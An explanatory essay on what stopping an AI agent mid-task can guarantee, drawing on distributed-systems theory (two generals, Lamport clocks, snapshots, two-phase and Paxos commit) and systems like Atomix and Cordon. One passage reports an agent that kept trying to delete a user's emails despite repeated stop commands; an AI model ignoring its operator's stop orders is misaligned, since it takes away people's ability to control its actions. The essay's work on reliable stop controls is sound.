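# What it means to stop an AI agent whose actions are already in flight

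## What is still happening when someone presses Stop?

An AI agent consists of a language model that chooses actions in a loop and a program that carries them out. People use agents to write software, sort mail and book travel. Many agents have a Stop button, and lawmakers have begun to ask for one. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, finds that such rules rarely specify who may press the button, when, or what counts as a safe state afterwards.

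A more basic gap is that "stopped" has no clear meaning for an AI agent. An agent does most of its work on computers owned by others, such as an airline or a mail provider. When someone presses Stop, some of its actions have finished, others have been sent but not answered, and another part of the same agent may be about to send one more.

### The loop and the program around it

A language model only produces text. A program called the harness turns that text into action. It sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs any tool calls in the reply, and sends the results back.

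*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's instruction into a longer text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run a particular tool with particular inputs. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message and no further tool calls. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then.

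An agent's tool calls run in parallel and finish out of order, as Joshi (2026) points out in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions drawn mostly from building one such harness. A stop can therefore arrive when one call has finished, a second is running and a third is still waiting to start.

Some tool calls, such as looking up a timetable, leave the world as it was. Others have an effect, meaning a change outside the agent, such as a new row in a hotel's database, a charge on a card, or a message in someone's inbox. The model never produces an effect by itself. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the sending depends on the program that holds the email account. This helps anyone who wants to stop an agent, because the harness is conventional software, and its operator can revoke its passwords or cut its connection whatever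 the model writes.

An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, and give each of them part of the task. Each subagent has its own loop and makes its own tool calls, often at the same time as the parent agent. A stop that reaches the parent still has to reach the subagents.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the stop controls in six agent frameworks, uses the term "commit point" for the moment after which a tool can no longer revoke an effect on its own. Khan's examples of such effects are an email handed off for delivery and a request that captures a payment. The harness can abandon any work done before the commit point, such as composing the email or working out the price.

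The commit point is when the sender loses the ability to guarantee, by itself, that an action won't happen. The effect may come later. Once a booking request has left the harness, the harness alone cannot guarantee that the booking won't happen. The hotel's computer may record the booking a second or a minute later, or reject it because the room is gone.

### Three questions in one word

"Has the agent stopped?" combines three questions: whether the model produces anything more, whether any new effects begin, and what happens to effects that had already begun. A control that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

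The model's output is the easiest part to halt, provided the stop acts on the harness, the program that carries out the model's requests. A typed "stop" is just more text for the model to consider. Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta AI, ran into something like this difference in February 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue reported that an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, tried to delete emails from Yue's inbox despite repeated commands to stop, until Yue ended it on the computer that hosted it. When the harness closes its connection to the model, generation usually stops quickly, within a few hundred milliseconds according to an engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *The Downstream API That Kept Writing After the User Cancelled the Conversation*.

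Tool calls can still start after the model has stopped writing. Suppose the model's last reply contained three tool calls, and the harness had started only the first when someone pressed Stop. The other two may still start because the harness already has the requests. Whether they do depends on where the harness checks for a stop. Joshi describes two designs: a check once per step of the loop, which adds little overhead but can let a tool start after the stop, and a check before every tool start and every new request to the model. Conversely, a harness could refuse all further tool calls but still let the model write a closing summary for the user.

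Subagents complicate the question of new effects because a stop may not reach every part of the agent. *Agentao* (2026) presents a harness in which a user can cancel a turn (everything the agent does in response to one message), a single tool call, or a subagent's background task. Someone who presses Stop probably means to cancel all of these.

The harness has the least control over effects that have already begun. It can close the connection over which it sent a request, but tianpan.co describes three things that may then happen on the receiving server. The server may detect the closed connection before it has written anything, and drop the request. It may detect it only after writing the change, so the change stands and only the reply is lost. Or it may have put the request in a queue, and a different machine carries it out perhaps ten seconds later, for a conversation that no longer exists.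 People who press Stop tend to assume the first outcome, but all three can look the same from the harness.

An explicit cancel message stops the work only if the receiver acts on it. *Airlock* (2026) notes in its comparison of frameworks that under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancel message "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Even on the user's own machine, a command in Joshi's harness that was reported as aborted kept running and completed its side effect in all three trials.

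Perez reaches a similar result by asking where a halt can act at all, and lists six places:

- the model
- the harness's connections to its tools
- the server that runs the harness
- the servers that run the model
- the processors underneath
- the power supply

A halt at any one of the six is only partial. If the model's servers stop answering, the harness and the tool calls it has already issued keep running. If someone shuts down the harness's server, everyone else can still use the model, and somebody can restart the harness on another machine. Cutting the power may destroy the logs of what the agent did. None of the six halts recalls a message or payment already sent.

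### A trip interrupted at ten seconds

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to arrange a trip, watches it work, and presses Stop 10.0 seconds after it starts. By then the agent has interacted with three outside companies' systems, and a subagent is working with a fourth.

Someone presses Stop at 10 seconds. The airline confirmed a refundable hold on a flight at 5 seconds. The harness sent a hotel booking at 9.6 seconds, with a cancellation fee of 40 euros, and has not received a reply. At 9.9 seconds it handed a confirmation email to the mail server. The subagent is still arranging a rental car. The stop message takes 0.3 seconds to reach the subagent, which sends a request to the rental company at 10.2 seconds, before the message arrives.

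The flight hold is complete, and the airline's record matches the agent's. The traveller can keep the seat or give it back. Pressing Stop did not affect the hold, which stays in place until somebody releases it or it expires.

The hotel booking has an unknown outcome. Four tenths of a second of silence means very little here. Expedia Group's *Common error responses*, a guide for developers who sell its hotel rooms and flights through their own software, puts the usual wait for a confirmed booking at 13 to 30 seconds, and some bookings take up to 5 minutes. An error message in place of silence would not settle the matter either, since the fault may have struck after the system created the booking. This is ordinary traffic and has nothing to do with agents or Stop buttons: Expedia Group tells developers to expect server errors on up to 5 or 6 per cent of booking calls. At 10.0 seconds, then,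 the traveller may owe the hotel nothing, or may have a room that costs 40 euros to give up. (Why no cleverer harness could simply have known which is a matter of proof, and an old one.)

The email has been sent and cannot be recalled. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a draft revision of the internet mail standard, describes a "formal handoff of responsibility" once the receiving server has reported success. That server must then either deliver the message or report that it could not. The message could still bounce, but the agent has no further part in that. If the email mentions the hotel, it announces a booking that nobody has yet seen confirmed, and the only way to correct it is to send a second email.

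The subagent sent the car rental request after the traveller pressed Stop, though no part of the system malfunctioned. It acted on the last instructions it had, one tenth of a second before new ones arrived. From 10.2 seconds onwards, the outcome of the car request is unknown, like that of the hotel request. The traveller has a different complaint about the car, because the hotel request was already out when they pressed Stop.

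Suppose the screen describes all this as "cancelled". In software, the word often means that a program stopped a task before finishing it. A traveller might think the booking never went through, while a hotel clerk would mean that a booking was made and then reversed. At 10.3 seconds, when the stop has reached every part of the agent, the four actions compare as follows.

| Action | Class | Did the harness give up on it midway? | Did it fail to take effect? | Has somebody reversed it? |
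|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight hold | Done and reversible | No | No | No, but the traveller can |
| Hotel booking | Unknown outcome | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Confirmation email | Done and irreversible | No | No | No, and nobody can |
| Car rental | Begun after the stop | Yes | Unknown | No |

No column has a "yes" in every row, so "cancelled" is not true of all four actions in any of these senses. "Completed" is true of the flight and the email, but may or may not be true of the other two. A traveller who reads "cancelled" and books a different hotel may end up paying for two rooms, and one who assumes the booking went through may arrive to find no room. Joshi addresses a narrower version of this problem, what a harness should tell its own model after a stop, and lists separate wordings for a call that did not run, a call that did not finish and a call that another agent stopped.

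Better labels would help the traveller, but they would not settle what the button guarantees, and existing definitions disagree about that. Joshi's rule is that once the harness has accepted a stop, no tool starts and no new request goes to the model. Khan's stricter rule is that once the person who ordered the stop has seen it take effect, no further effect of the run may pass its commit point. Suppose the hotel tool had started at 9.6 seconds, spent half a second checking prices, and sent its booking at 10.1. If the screen had shown "Stopped" at 10.0, that booking would have satisfied Joshi's rule but broken Khan's. The traveller may well have expected an even stricter rule, that nothing in anybody's records changes after 10.0 seconds. With the actual figures, the hotel's computer records the booking at 12 seconds, which breaks only this third rule.

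Whether the rules hold also depends on which moment counts as the stop. The car request went out 0.2 seconds after the traveller pressed the button but 0.1 seconds before the stop reached the subagent. A harness could satisfy Khan's rule without misleading the traveller by showing "Stopped" only after the subagent has acknowledged the stop, at about 10.6 seconds if the acknowledgement takes as long to return as the stop took to arrive. The car request would then come before the stop that the traveller sees. The harness could also wait for the hotel's reply, but "Stopped" might then take five minutes to appear, and it would never appear if the hotel didn't reply.

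So the question is which precise definition of "stopped" a system can guarantee, and under what assumptions about the network, the subagents and the outside services. A system can easily guarantee that the main model's text stops, but the traveller would learn nothing from that about the 40 euros. Extending the guarantee to every outside record would make it depend on a hotel computer that the harness does not control.

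## Why can the person who stops an agent not know at once what it has done?

When the traveller pressed Stop, the harness had received no reply about the hotel booking. The network may have lost the request or the reply, or one of them may still be on its way. The harness has the same information in each of these cases, so if it displays "not booked" in one, it will display it in all of them, and will be wrong if the hotel has already recorded the booking.

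In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) define a computer as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every possible history that would look the same to that computer so far. By this definition, the harness knows that it sent a booking request but not whether a booking exists. A cleverer program would not help, because the definition already credits the computer with everything that follows from its information. Sending more confirmations back and forth would not help either, as an old puzzle shows.

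### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by messenger. The trip takes an hour, and the enemy may capture the messenger. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn". A can't tell whether the message arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A couldn't tell whether that message arrived.

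Halpern and Moses, who credit the puzzle to the database researcher Jim Gray, prove that no number of messages is enough. Suppose a procedure ensures that the generals always attack together or not at all, and that on some nights they do attack. Take one of those nights with the fewest messages delivered before the attack. At least one message was delivered that night, because neither general attacks if no messages are delivered. Suppose A sent the last one delivered.

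If the enemy instead captures the messenger carrying that last message, and every messenger after that, the night looks exactly the same to A, because A received nothing after sending the message on the original night. So A still attacks, and since the procedure works, B attacks too. But the generals have now attacked with one message fewer than the minimum, which is a contradiction, so no such procedure exists.

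The result holds even if every messenger gets through, because each general has to allow for the possibility that one was lost. Dahlin calls the problem "one of the few things in CS that is just impossible" in lecture notes for a University of Texas systems course.

In the hotel example, counting on the room corresponds to attacking, and the traveller should count on a room exactly when the hotel is holding one. Suppose the hotel first makes an offer and books the room only when the harness confirms. If the traveller presses Stop before the harness confirms, they know there is no booking. If they press it just after the confirmation has left, they again can't tell whether the room is booked. A receipt for the confirmation helps if it arrives, but if it doesn't, the silence again has several possible explanations. Extra steps can move or shorten the period in which a stop leaves the outcome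 unknown, but they can't remove it. Databases face the same limit in two-phase commit, their standard procedure for making several machines accept or drop a change together.

Halpern and Moses show that a procedure can guarantee that neither general ever attacks alone only if neither ever attacks. Likewise, if a network may lose any message, a booking system that must never let the two sides disagree about whether a room is booked can never book one.

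The proof concerns only certainty, so high confidence is still possible. Halpern and Moses note that a procedure can make a joint attack very likely, given suitable assumptions about how often messages get through. If A sends five messengers and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of capture, all five are captured once in 100,000 attempts on average. But failures may not be independent. If an agent sends five copies of a booking request over one broken connection, all five fail.

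### Before and after on different machines

The traveller might ask only for a list of everything the agent did before Stop. The example gives every event a time to a tenth of a second, but those times come from an imaginary clock that none of the computers can read, so the computers can't use them to make the list.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defines "before" without any clock. An event *a* happened before an event *b* in these cases:

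- Both took place in the same process (one program carrying out its steps in order), and *a* came first.
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

If no chain runs in either direction, the events are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other.

The airline's confirmation at 5 seconds happened before Stop, because a reply had carried it to the harness. Anything the subagent does after the stop message arrives at 10.3 seconds happens after Stop. The car request at 10.2 seconds is concurrent with Stop, because the stop message had not yet reached the subagent and no news of the request had reached the harness. The hotel's own entry is also concurrent with Stop, and would be even if the hotel had made it at 9.8 seconds, as long as no word of it had reached the harness by 10.0.

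Some events are definitely before Stop and some definitely after, but concurrent events could go on either side without contradicting any message that was sent. Lamport shows how to put all events in a single order. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events and stamps it on every message. A process that receives a message makes sure its own counter is higher than the stamp. Sorting by counter, with an arbitrary rule for ties, gives one of the many possible orders in which no effect comes before its cause. If the harness's counter is at 40 when the traveller presses Stop and the subagent's is at 12 when it requests the car, the car request comes first. If the subagent had gone through more events beforehand and its counter had reached 60, the request would come second, although nothing about the request or the stop had changed.

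Real clocks can help establish the order of events. Lamport assumes that a typical crystal clock drifts by at most one part in a million, less than a tenth of a second a day, and proves that computers exchanging messages can keep their clocks within roughly d(2κτ + ξ) of each other. The largest number of hops between two computers is d, the drift rate is κ, the longest gap between messages on a connection is τ, and the unpredictable part of a message's delay is ξ. For two directly connected computers that exchange a message every 10 seconds, with up to 0.05 seconds of unpredictable delay, the limit is 0.05002 seconds, almost all of it from the unpredictable delay. Clocks that good would correctly place the car request, at 10.2 seconds, after Stop. They could not order two events 0.03 seconds apart, and they would not help place the hotel's events unless the hotel's clock were synchronized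 too. The harness also has to wait for the subagent's log before it can compare any times.

People can also act through channels that the computers don't record. In Lamport's example, someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a second request on another. The system may list the second request first, because it has no record of the phone call. Similarly, if a traveller presses Stop and then phones the rental company to block the booking, the counters might place the block before the stop. One of Lamport's remedies is for the caller to pass on the timestamp of the first request, so that the second can get a later one.

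### Recording a state that makes sense

There may be no unique "before Stop", but only some ways of dividing events into before and after make sense. A cut divides them by picking one moment in each process's history and counting everything up to that moment as inside. The moments can differ between processes. A cut is consistent if it includes the sending of every message whose receipt it includes.

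The agent's log at 9.5 seconds and the hotel's records at 12.5 seconds make an inconsistent cut, because together they show a booking but no request for it. The agent's log at 10.0 seconds and the hotel's records at 11 seconds make a consistent cut, in which the agent has sent the request but the hotel has not yet recorded it. A message is in transit if the cut includes its sending but not its receipt.

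In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), Chandy and Lamport gave a method for recording a consistent cut while the system keeps running. They compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, which is too wide for one picture and needs several photographers, who can't all press the shutter at once. Poor timing can make the combined record wrong, as in their example of two computers that pass a single token back and forth. If someone records the first computer while it holds the token, and the connection just after the token has left, the record shows two tokens. If they record the connection before the token leaves, and the computer afterwards, the record shows none. If the token were a 40-euro payment, the accounts would show the money twice or not at all.

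Their method uses a special message, the marker:

1. One process records its own state, then sends a marker on each outgoing connection before sending anything else there.
2. A process that has not yet recorded its state does so when its first marker arrives. It records the connection that brought the marker as empty, and sends markers of its own in the same way.
3. On every other incoming connection, a process that has recorded its state lists the messages that arrive from then until the marker does. These were in transit.

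Suppose the harness starts a recording when the traveller presses Stop, recording its own state at 10.0 seconds and sending a marker to the subagent. At 10.1 the subagent sends the harness a list of available cars, and at 10.2 it sends its request to the rental company. The marker reaches the subagent at 10.3. The subagent then records its state, which includes the car request, and returns a marker. The harness receives the list at 10.4 and the returned marker at 10.6, so it records the list as a message in transit. The cut includes the car request even though the subagent sent it after the traveller pressed Stop.

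The recorded state may never have existed. If the harness wrote "stopping" in its log at 10.1, the snapshot shows the car request sent and the log line missing, a combination that never occurred. Chandy and Lamport prove that this does no harm. Neither event influenced the other, so swapping their order does not affect either process. Enough such swaps turn the real history into an equally possible one that passes through the recorded state and reaches the same final state.

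This makes a snapshot reliable for facts that stay true once they become true, which Chandy and Lamport call stable. If a stable fact holds in the snapshot, it still holds when the recording is complete. "The subagent has sent a car request" is stable, but "the hotel has a room in the traveller's name" is not, because somebody may cancel the room. Chandy and Lamport also give the example "the computation has terminated", which matters when checking whether a whole tree of agents has finished.

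Taking a snapshot doesn't stop running work, because Chandy and Lamport designed the method not to interfere with it. To use a snapshot as a stop, the designer of a harness would have to add a rule that no process starts a new effect after recording its state, so that the marker also serves as the stop order.

The method also assumes that connections lose nothing and deliver messages in order, and that every process takes part. An operator can meet these conditions for a harness and its subagents, but the hotel will not record its state and send markers when a traveller stops the agent. So the snapshot covers the agent's own parts, and for outside companies it can only list requests that have received no reply.

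A stronger guarantee would be that everyone involved learns at the same instant that the agent has stopped. Halpern and Moses show that this requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level, so messages can't create common knowledge of a new fact if the network may lose them or delay them without limit. Even a small uncertainty about delivery time prevents it. Suppose every message arrives either at once or exactly a tenth of a second later, and carries no time of sending. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" then takes another tenth of a second, so common knowledge is never reached. If every message took exactly a tenth of a second, and everyone knew this, messages could create common knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Regained (2023)* proposes a less strict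 definition for settings in which the traditional kind does not arise.

### What waiting can settle

Halpern and Moses prove that, if messages may never arrive, no procedure can guarantee that when one general attacks the other will eventually attack too, even if they don't have to attack at the same time. The traveller needs less than the generals do. A single reply from the hotel is enough to show the harness whether the booking was made, and the hotel doesn't have to know that the reply reached the harness. That reply usually arrives, and the proof rules out only a guarantee that it will.

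Suppose instead that a message always gets through eventually if the sender keeps repeating it. The harness can then keep asking the hotel whether the booking exists until it gets an answer, though nobody can say when that will be. After presenting the generals' problem, Dahlin turns to a similar substitute, at-least-once delivery by request and acknowledgement. Repeating a question is safe, but repeating the booking request could book two rooms unless the hotel recognises the repeat.

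If the harness asks the hotel whether it made the booking, a "yes" is conclusive, but a "no" may not be. Suppose the harness asks at 10.5 seconds, while the original request is still waiting in a queue. The hotel truthfully replies that it has no booking, and at 12 seconds its computer records the room. A "no" is final only if the request can no longer take effect. An in-order connection would ensure this if the hotel also handled requests in order, since the question would then stay behind the booking request, much as a marker does. But many booking systems use queues and several servers, so the harness can't rely on this.

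A limit on delays would also make the "no" final. Suppose that a request takes at most 1 second to reach the hotel, if it arrives at all, and that the hotel finishes with it within 5 minutes, the longest time Expedia Group mentions. By 310.6 seconds the hotel has either recorded the booking or never will. If the harness checks after that, either answer is final. If the network also delivers every message within a known time, the harness can calculate in advance the latest time at which it will have that answer. Lamport points out that without physical time a failed process can't be told apart from one that is only pausing, and that users conclude a system has crashed because they have waited too long. But a timeout gives certainty only if the delay limit it relies on actually holds, and Expedia Group's 5 minutes is a description of how long some bookings take, not a promise.

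Limits on message delay also help with the agent's own subagents. If a stop message always reaches every subagent between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds after the harness sends it, and each subagent obeys at once, they all stop within 0.2 seconds of one another. The harness can treat them all as stopped 0.3 seconds after sending the message, without waiting for acknowledgements. Halpern and Moses show that without a limit on delays, no procedure can guarantee that the subagents stop within any fixed time of one another, even if every message eventually arrives. Machines that may crash add a further difficulty, which the FLP theorem addresses.

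### Two definitions that survive

No harness with an unanswered request outside can promise that everybody's records will freeze at 10.0 seconds, but two weaker definitions of "stopped" remain.

An agent is *stopped as ordered* if there is a recorded consistent cut through all its parts, no part sends a request for an effect after its own point in the cut, and the record lists every such request sent before those points. This requires the parts to obey and the messages between them to get through. In the example, the harness's point is 10.0 seconds and the subagent's is 10.3. The harness can confirm that the agent is stopped as ordered only at 10.6 seconds, when the subagent's marker returns. If the harness waits until then to show "Stopped", it also satisfies Khan's rule against later effects.

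An agent is *stopped as settled* if it is stopped as ordered and the stopping side knows the final outcome of every request on the list. Reaching this state also depends on the outside companies. If their answers eventually get through, the agent will reach it at some unknown time. If every delay has a firm limit, the harness can give a deadline. If the hotel never answers, the agent remains stopped as ordered, and the traveller still doesn't know about the 40 euros.

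## Can an agent's actions be made all-or-nothing?

Databases have long used atomic commit to prevent half-finished work. When a change has to reach several machines, they all agree either to make it permanent or to drop it. For the trip, this would mean booking the flight, room and car together or booking none of them, so stopping the agent could never leave the traveller with a room but no flight.

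*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) gives two safety rules. A participant that has committed or aborted stays that way, and no participant may commit if another aborts. A procedure that always aborts would satisfy both rules, so the paper also requires the participants to commit if all of them are willing and neither the machines nor the network fails.

### Two-phase commit, message by message

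Suppose the airline, the hotel and the rental company all support two-phase commit, and the harness acts as the coordinator.

1. The harness sends each company a "prepare" message with the details of the booking.
2. Each company checks whether it can provide what the traveller wants. If it can't, it replies "no". If it can, it sets the seat, room or car aside, writes "prepared" in a log that survives a crash, and replies "yes".
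3. When the harness has three yes votes, it writes "commit" in its own log. If a company votes no or takes too long, the harness writes "abort".
4. The harness sends the decision to the companies, which record it and either make the bookings final or release them.

The exchange takes nine messages, three for each company. It also takes four log writes by the time the harness has decided, because each company 
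logs a "prepared" record and the harness logs its own "commit".

A company can pull out for any reason before it votes, but a yes vote is a promise not to. Skeen and Stonebraker (1983), in *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System*, list an abort by the user as one possible reason, and point out that every participant must give up the right to pull out before any of them can commit. The harness gives up this right last, when it writes "commit".

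Whether Stop works now depends only on whether the harness has already written "commit". Suppose the harness has all three votes at 9.8 seconds and the traveller presses Stop at 10.0. If the harness has not yet written "commit", it writes "abort" and tells the companies to release everything. If it wrote "commit" at 9.9, Stop is too late and all three bookings will go through, even if no company has received the decision yet. In both cases the harness can tell the traveller the outcome immediately, which it could not do for the hotel booking in the original example.

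Whether a stop comes in time to prevent an effect is well defined if the effect can't happen until "commit" is written in a log and the stop has to write "abort" in the same place. A single process writes the log, so one of the two always comes first, even if the button press and an event on a distant computer are concurrent. Clocks don't need to agree, because the order depends on when the stop reaches the log, not when the traveller presses the button. If they press Stop on a phone at 10.0 seconds and the message takes 0.2 seconds to reach the harness, a "commit" written at 10.1 seconds still comes first.

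The record must also cover every participant. In the example, the subagent dealing with the rental company might bring the company in after the harness has collected the other votes. Gray and Lamport describe a "close" operation that prevents anyone else from joining. The coordinator can commit only after closing the list of participants and receiving a yes from everyone on it. The rental company must join before the list closes for the same record to decide its booking.

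Two-phase commit moves the uncertainty about unanswered messages from the harness to the companies, which have voted and don't yet know the result.

### Waiting for a coordinator that has gone

Suppose the hotel votes yes, but the harness and the airline's computer both crash before the hotel learns the outcome. The airline may have voted no, which would cancel the trip. Or everyone may have voted yes, and the airline may have received "commit" and booked the seat just before its computer failed. The rental company also voted yes, but it can't tell the hotel which happened. If the hotel releases the room or books it, it may contradict the airline, so it has to wait until one of the crashed computers recovers. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) uses a case like this to show that two-phase commit can block.

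Meanwhile, the hotel can't sell the room to anyone else. Skeen and Stonebraker consider this unacceptable for many applications, because one unreliable machine can make data on reliable machines unavailable. An agent's harness may well run on the unreliable machine, such as a laptop that somebody can close. Killing the harness is also a poor way to stop an agent in the middle of a two-phase commit. If the harness hasn't written "commit", it will abort when it restarts, but until then the companies have to keep everything set aside.

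Skeen worked out exactly when a commit procedure can avoid blocking. For each state that a participant may be in, list the states that the others could be in at the same moment. The procedure is non-blocking if and only if both of these hold for every participant:

- No state has both "committed" and "aborted" on its list.
- If a state has "committed" on its list, any participant in that state knows that everyone voted yes.

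A hotel that has voted yes and is waiting breaks both conditions. Skeen's remedy is to add a round, making the procedure three-phase commit. After collecting the votes, the coordinator first tells everyone that all the votes were yes, and sends "commit" only after they acknowledge this. If the coordinator then fails, a surviving participant takes over. It first brings the other survivors into the same state as itself, then commits if it had learned that all the votes were yes and aborts otherwise. This works as long as one participant survives.

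Skeen assumes, however, that the network never fails and that it reliably reports which machines have crashed. Skeen and Stonebraker later proved that no procedure can avoid blocking if the network can split in two and lose messages. They consider a run in which the airline and the hotel both commit, and what each company would do if the connection broke after a given step and it had to decide alone. At the beginning both would abort, and at the end both would commit. Each step changes the state of only one company, so after the first step that leads one company to commit, the other would still abort. If the connection breaks then, they disagree. Like the proof about the two generals, this one relies on a single step that changes one side's decision without the other side knowing.

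Skeen and Stonebraker describe lost messages as normal, especially in wide area networks. An agent that books over the internet uses such a network, so its commit procedure will sometimes have to block.

### The FLP theorem and Paxos Commit

Even if a network never loses a message, the processes using it aren't guaranteed to reach a decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1982), which appeared in a journal in 1985. The result, known as FLP, concerns consensus, in which several processes must agree on a value. *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a set of University of Rochester lecture slides, lists the requirements: every working process decides in finite time, they all decide on the same value, and some process proposed that value.

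FLP assumes that every message eventually arrives but may take any length of time, that the procedure makes no random choices, and that one process may crash. Under these assumptions, no procedure can guarantee all three requirements. Since a slow process looks the same as a crashed one, the other processes may wait forever for its vote, or go on without a vote that would have changed the result. Gray and Lamport note that a commit procedure therefore can't follow their two safety rules and also guarantee that it finishes. A procedure that always follows the rules can still finish in nearly every case.

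Gray and Lamport's own procedure, Paxos Commit, does this. It replaces the coordinator's single log with 2F + 1 machines, called acceptors, and keeps working if up to F of them fail. With F = 1, there are three acceptors and any one can crash. Each participant sends its vote to the acceptors, and a vote counts once a majority of them have stored it. The transaction commits if and only if the acceptors choose "yes" for every participant. One machine, the leader, collects the results and announces the outcome. If it crashes, another can take over and read what a majority of the acceptors have stored. If a participant's vote is missing and the acceptors cannot already have chosen "yes" for it, the leader has them record an abort. If two machines both act as leader, they may slow the procedure down, but they can't produce contradictory decisions.

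Surviving one failure requires a moderate number of extra messages. Gray and Lamport calculate that a transaction with five participants takes 12 messages with two-phase commit and 17 with Paxos Commit. When Paxos Commit is set up to tolerate no failures (F = 0), it has only one acceptor and is essentially the same as two-phase commit.

Paxos Commit changes what Stop can do, because the outcome is fixed as soon as a majority of acceptors have stored a yes for every participant, which may happen before the leader knows it, whereas in two-phase commit the coordinator can abort by itself until it writes "commit". To let the traveller keep a veto, a designer could make the harness a participant too. It would vote yes only when ready to let the trip go ahead, and no if the traveller pressed Stop first. The record of its vote would then determine whether Stop came in time.

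A hotel that has voted yes and then lost its connection to the acceptors still has to wait. Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* explains that commercial systems therefore let a participant that has already prepared decide alone, provided it records its decision. IBM's *Heuristic decisions* calls this a heuristic decision because the participant making it is not the one designated to do so.

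A heuristic decision may be wrong. HCL Software's *Independent actions that result in heuristic decisions* describes a database server that promises it can commit and then undoes its part, while the coordinator decides to commit. In the travel example, the hotel might give up after an hour and sell the room to someone else, although the harness had already written "commit". The traveller would then have a flight and a car but no room. The University of Washington lecture slide *Heuristic Commit* calls such a decision a guess. When the coordinator recovers, the participants have to find the wrong guesses and compensate for them. The hotel's log shows the contradiction but doesn't reverse the sale to the other guest.

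### Services without a "prepare" step

Most services that an agent uses won't accept a "prepare" message. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web services, mail servers and file systems offer neither two-phase commit nor try-confirm-cancel, a related scheme in which a service makes a reservation and later confirms or cancels it on request. No program on the agent's side can make effects at several such services atomic. Companies may also have commercial reasons to refuse, since a hotel that votes yes would let a stranger's software decide how long a room stays off the market.

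The nearest thing in common use is a reservation that expires, such as the refundable flight hold in the example. It resembles a yes vote with a time limit. If the harness disappears, the airline gets its seat back when the hold runs out. Stopping before confirmation is also easy, because the harness can do nothing.

But all-or-nothing then depends on timing. Suppose the flight hold expires at 15:00 and the hotel hold at 15:10. At 14:59 the harness sends both confirmations. If the one to the airline takes two minutes to arrive, the traveller gets the room but loses the seat. In effect, the expiry is a heuristic abort that the airline announced in advance. A harness can be set to confirm only when every hold has plenty of time left, but this guarantees all-or-nothing only if the confirmations have a maximum delay and no company refuses a valid one.

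### Holding effects back on the agent's side

If outside services don't wait, the harness can delay its own requests until the task is ready to settle. Three research systems from 2026 use versions of this approach.

Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, groups tool calls into transactions and handles each call according to whether it can be undone. It runs reversible actions immediately, so the agent gets the real confirmation for a flight hold or a refundable room. It holds back emails, transfers and other irreversible actions, and tells the agent only that they are queued. Changes to local files can wait in a buffer.

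Before Atomix releases anything irreversible, the program running the agent must "seal" the transaction, declaring that nothing more will be added to it. It can do this only when every tool call has returned, recorded its effect or been cancelled. Atomix then waits until no earlier work on the same resources, such as another agent's change to the same booking, can still arrive, and releases the emails. If the transaction aborts instead, Atomix discards the emails and tries to reverse the completed actions, starting with the latest.

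Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate Atomix with a very similar trip. In the traveller's case, Atomix would have held back the confirmation email at 9.9 seconds, because the transaction could not be sealed until the hotel replied. Pressing Stop at 10.0 would have discarded the email. The hotel booking would be as uncertain as without Atomix, since Atomix sends reversible bookings immediately.

One experiment tested how well Atomix stops emails and similar messages from going out when a transaction aborts. It included 500 trials, 100 for each of five causes of an abort, such as a failed tool or a timeout. None of the causes was a user pressing Stop, though a stop would use the same abort path. Atomix let out none of the 500 messages. A method that relied on compensation let out 400, and one that restored a saved state and reran the steps let out 200. Two other methods also let out none, but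 needed more code for each tool. In 500 matching trials where the message should go out, every method sent all 500.

In another experiment, the researchers made 30 per cent of tool calls go wrong during customer-service tasks for a shop. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57 per cent) without leaving duplicates or unfinished work. Restoring and replaying completed 16 (53 per cent), which is effectively a tie, and the other methods completed at most 7 per cent. Atomix's advantage over replay is therefore more in the effects it keeps from leaving the system than in the number of tasks it finishes.

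These results depend on every effect passing through Atomix and on a correct description of every tool. When the researchers gave the message-sending tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out. The prototype also runs as a single process on one machine. And if a transaction contains two irreversible actions, Atomix releases them one after the other. If the second keeps failing, the first can't be recalled, and Atomix reports a partial commit. (An outside gate that no tool call can bypass is a separate design problem.)

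Cordon, a system described by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) in a paper of the same name, holds back more. The agent changes files in a private copy, and all outside actions wait in an "outbox". At the end, Cordon examines the whole task, including which earlier results led to which actions, so it can detect that a harmless-looking message contains a summary of a secret file.

Before committing, Cordon writes a manifest that lists the staged files and the waiting actions. If it crashes after that, it uses the manifest to finish the file changes or roll them back. If an outside action has already been sent, Cordon won't send it again unless there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Without that evidence, it leaves the action for audit or compensation. So Cordon can make file changes all-or-nothing, but the outcome of a message it has already sent may remain unknown.

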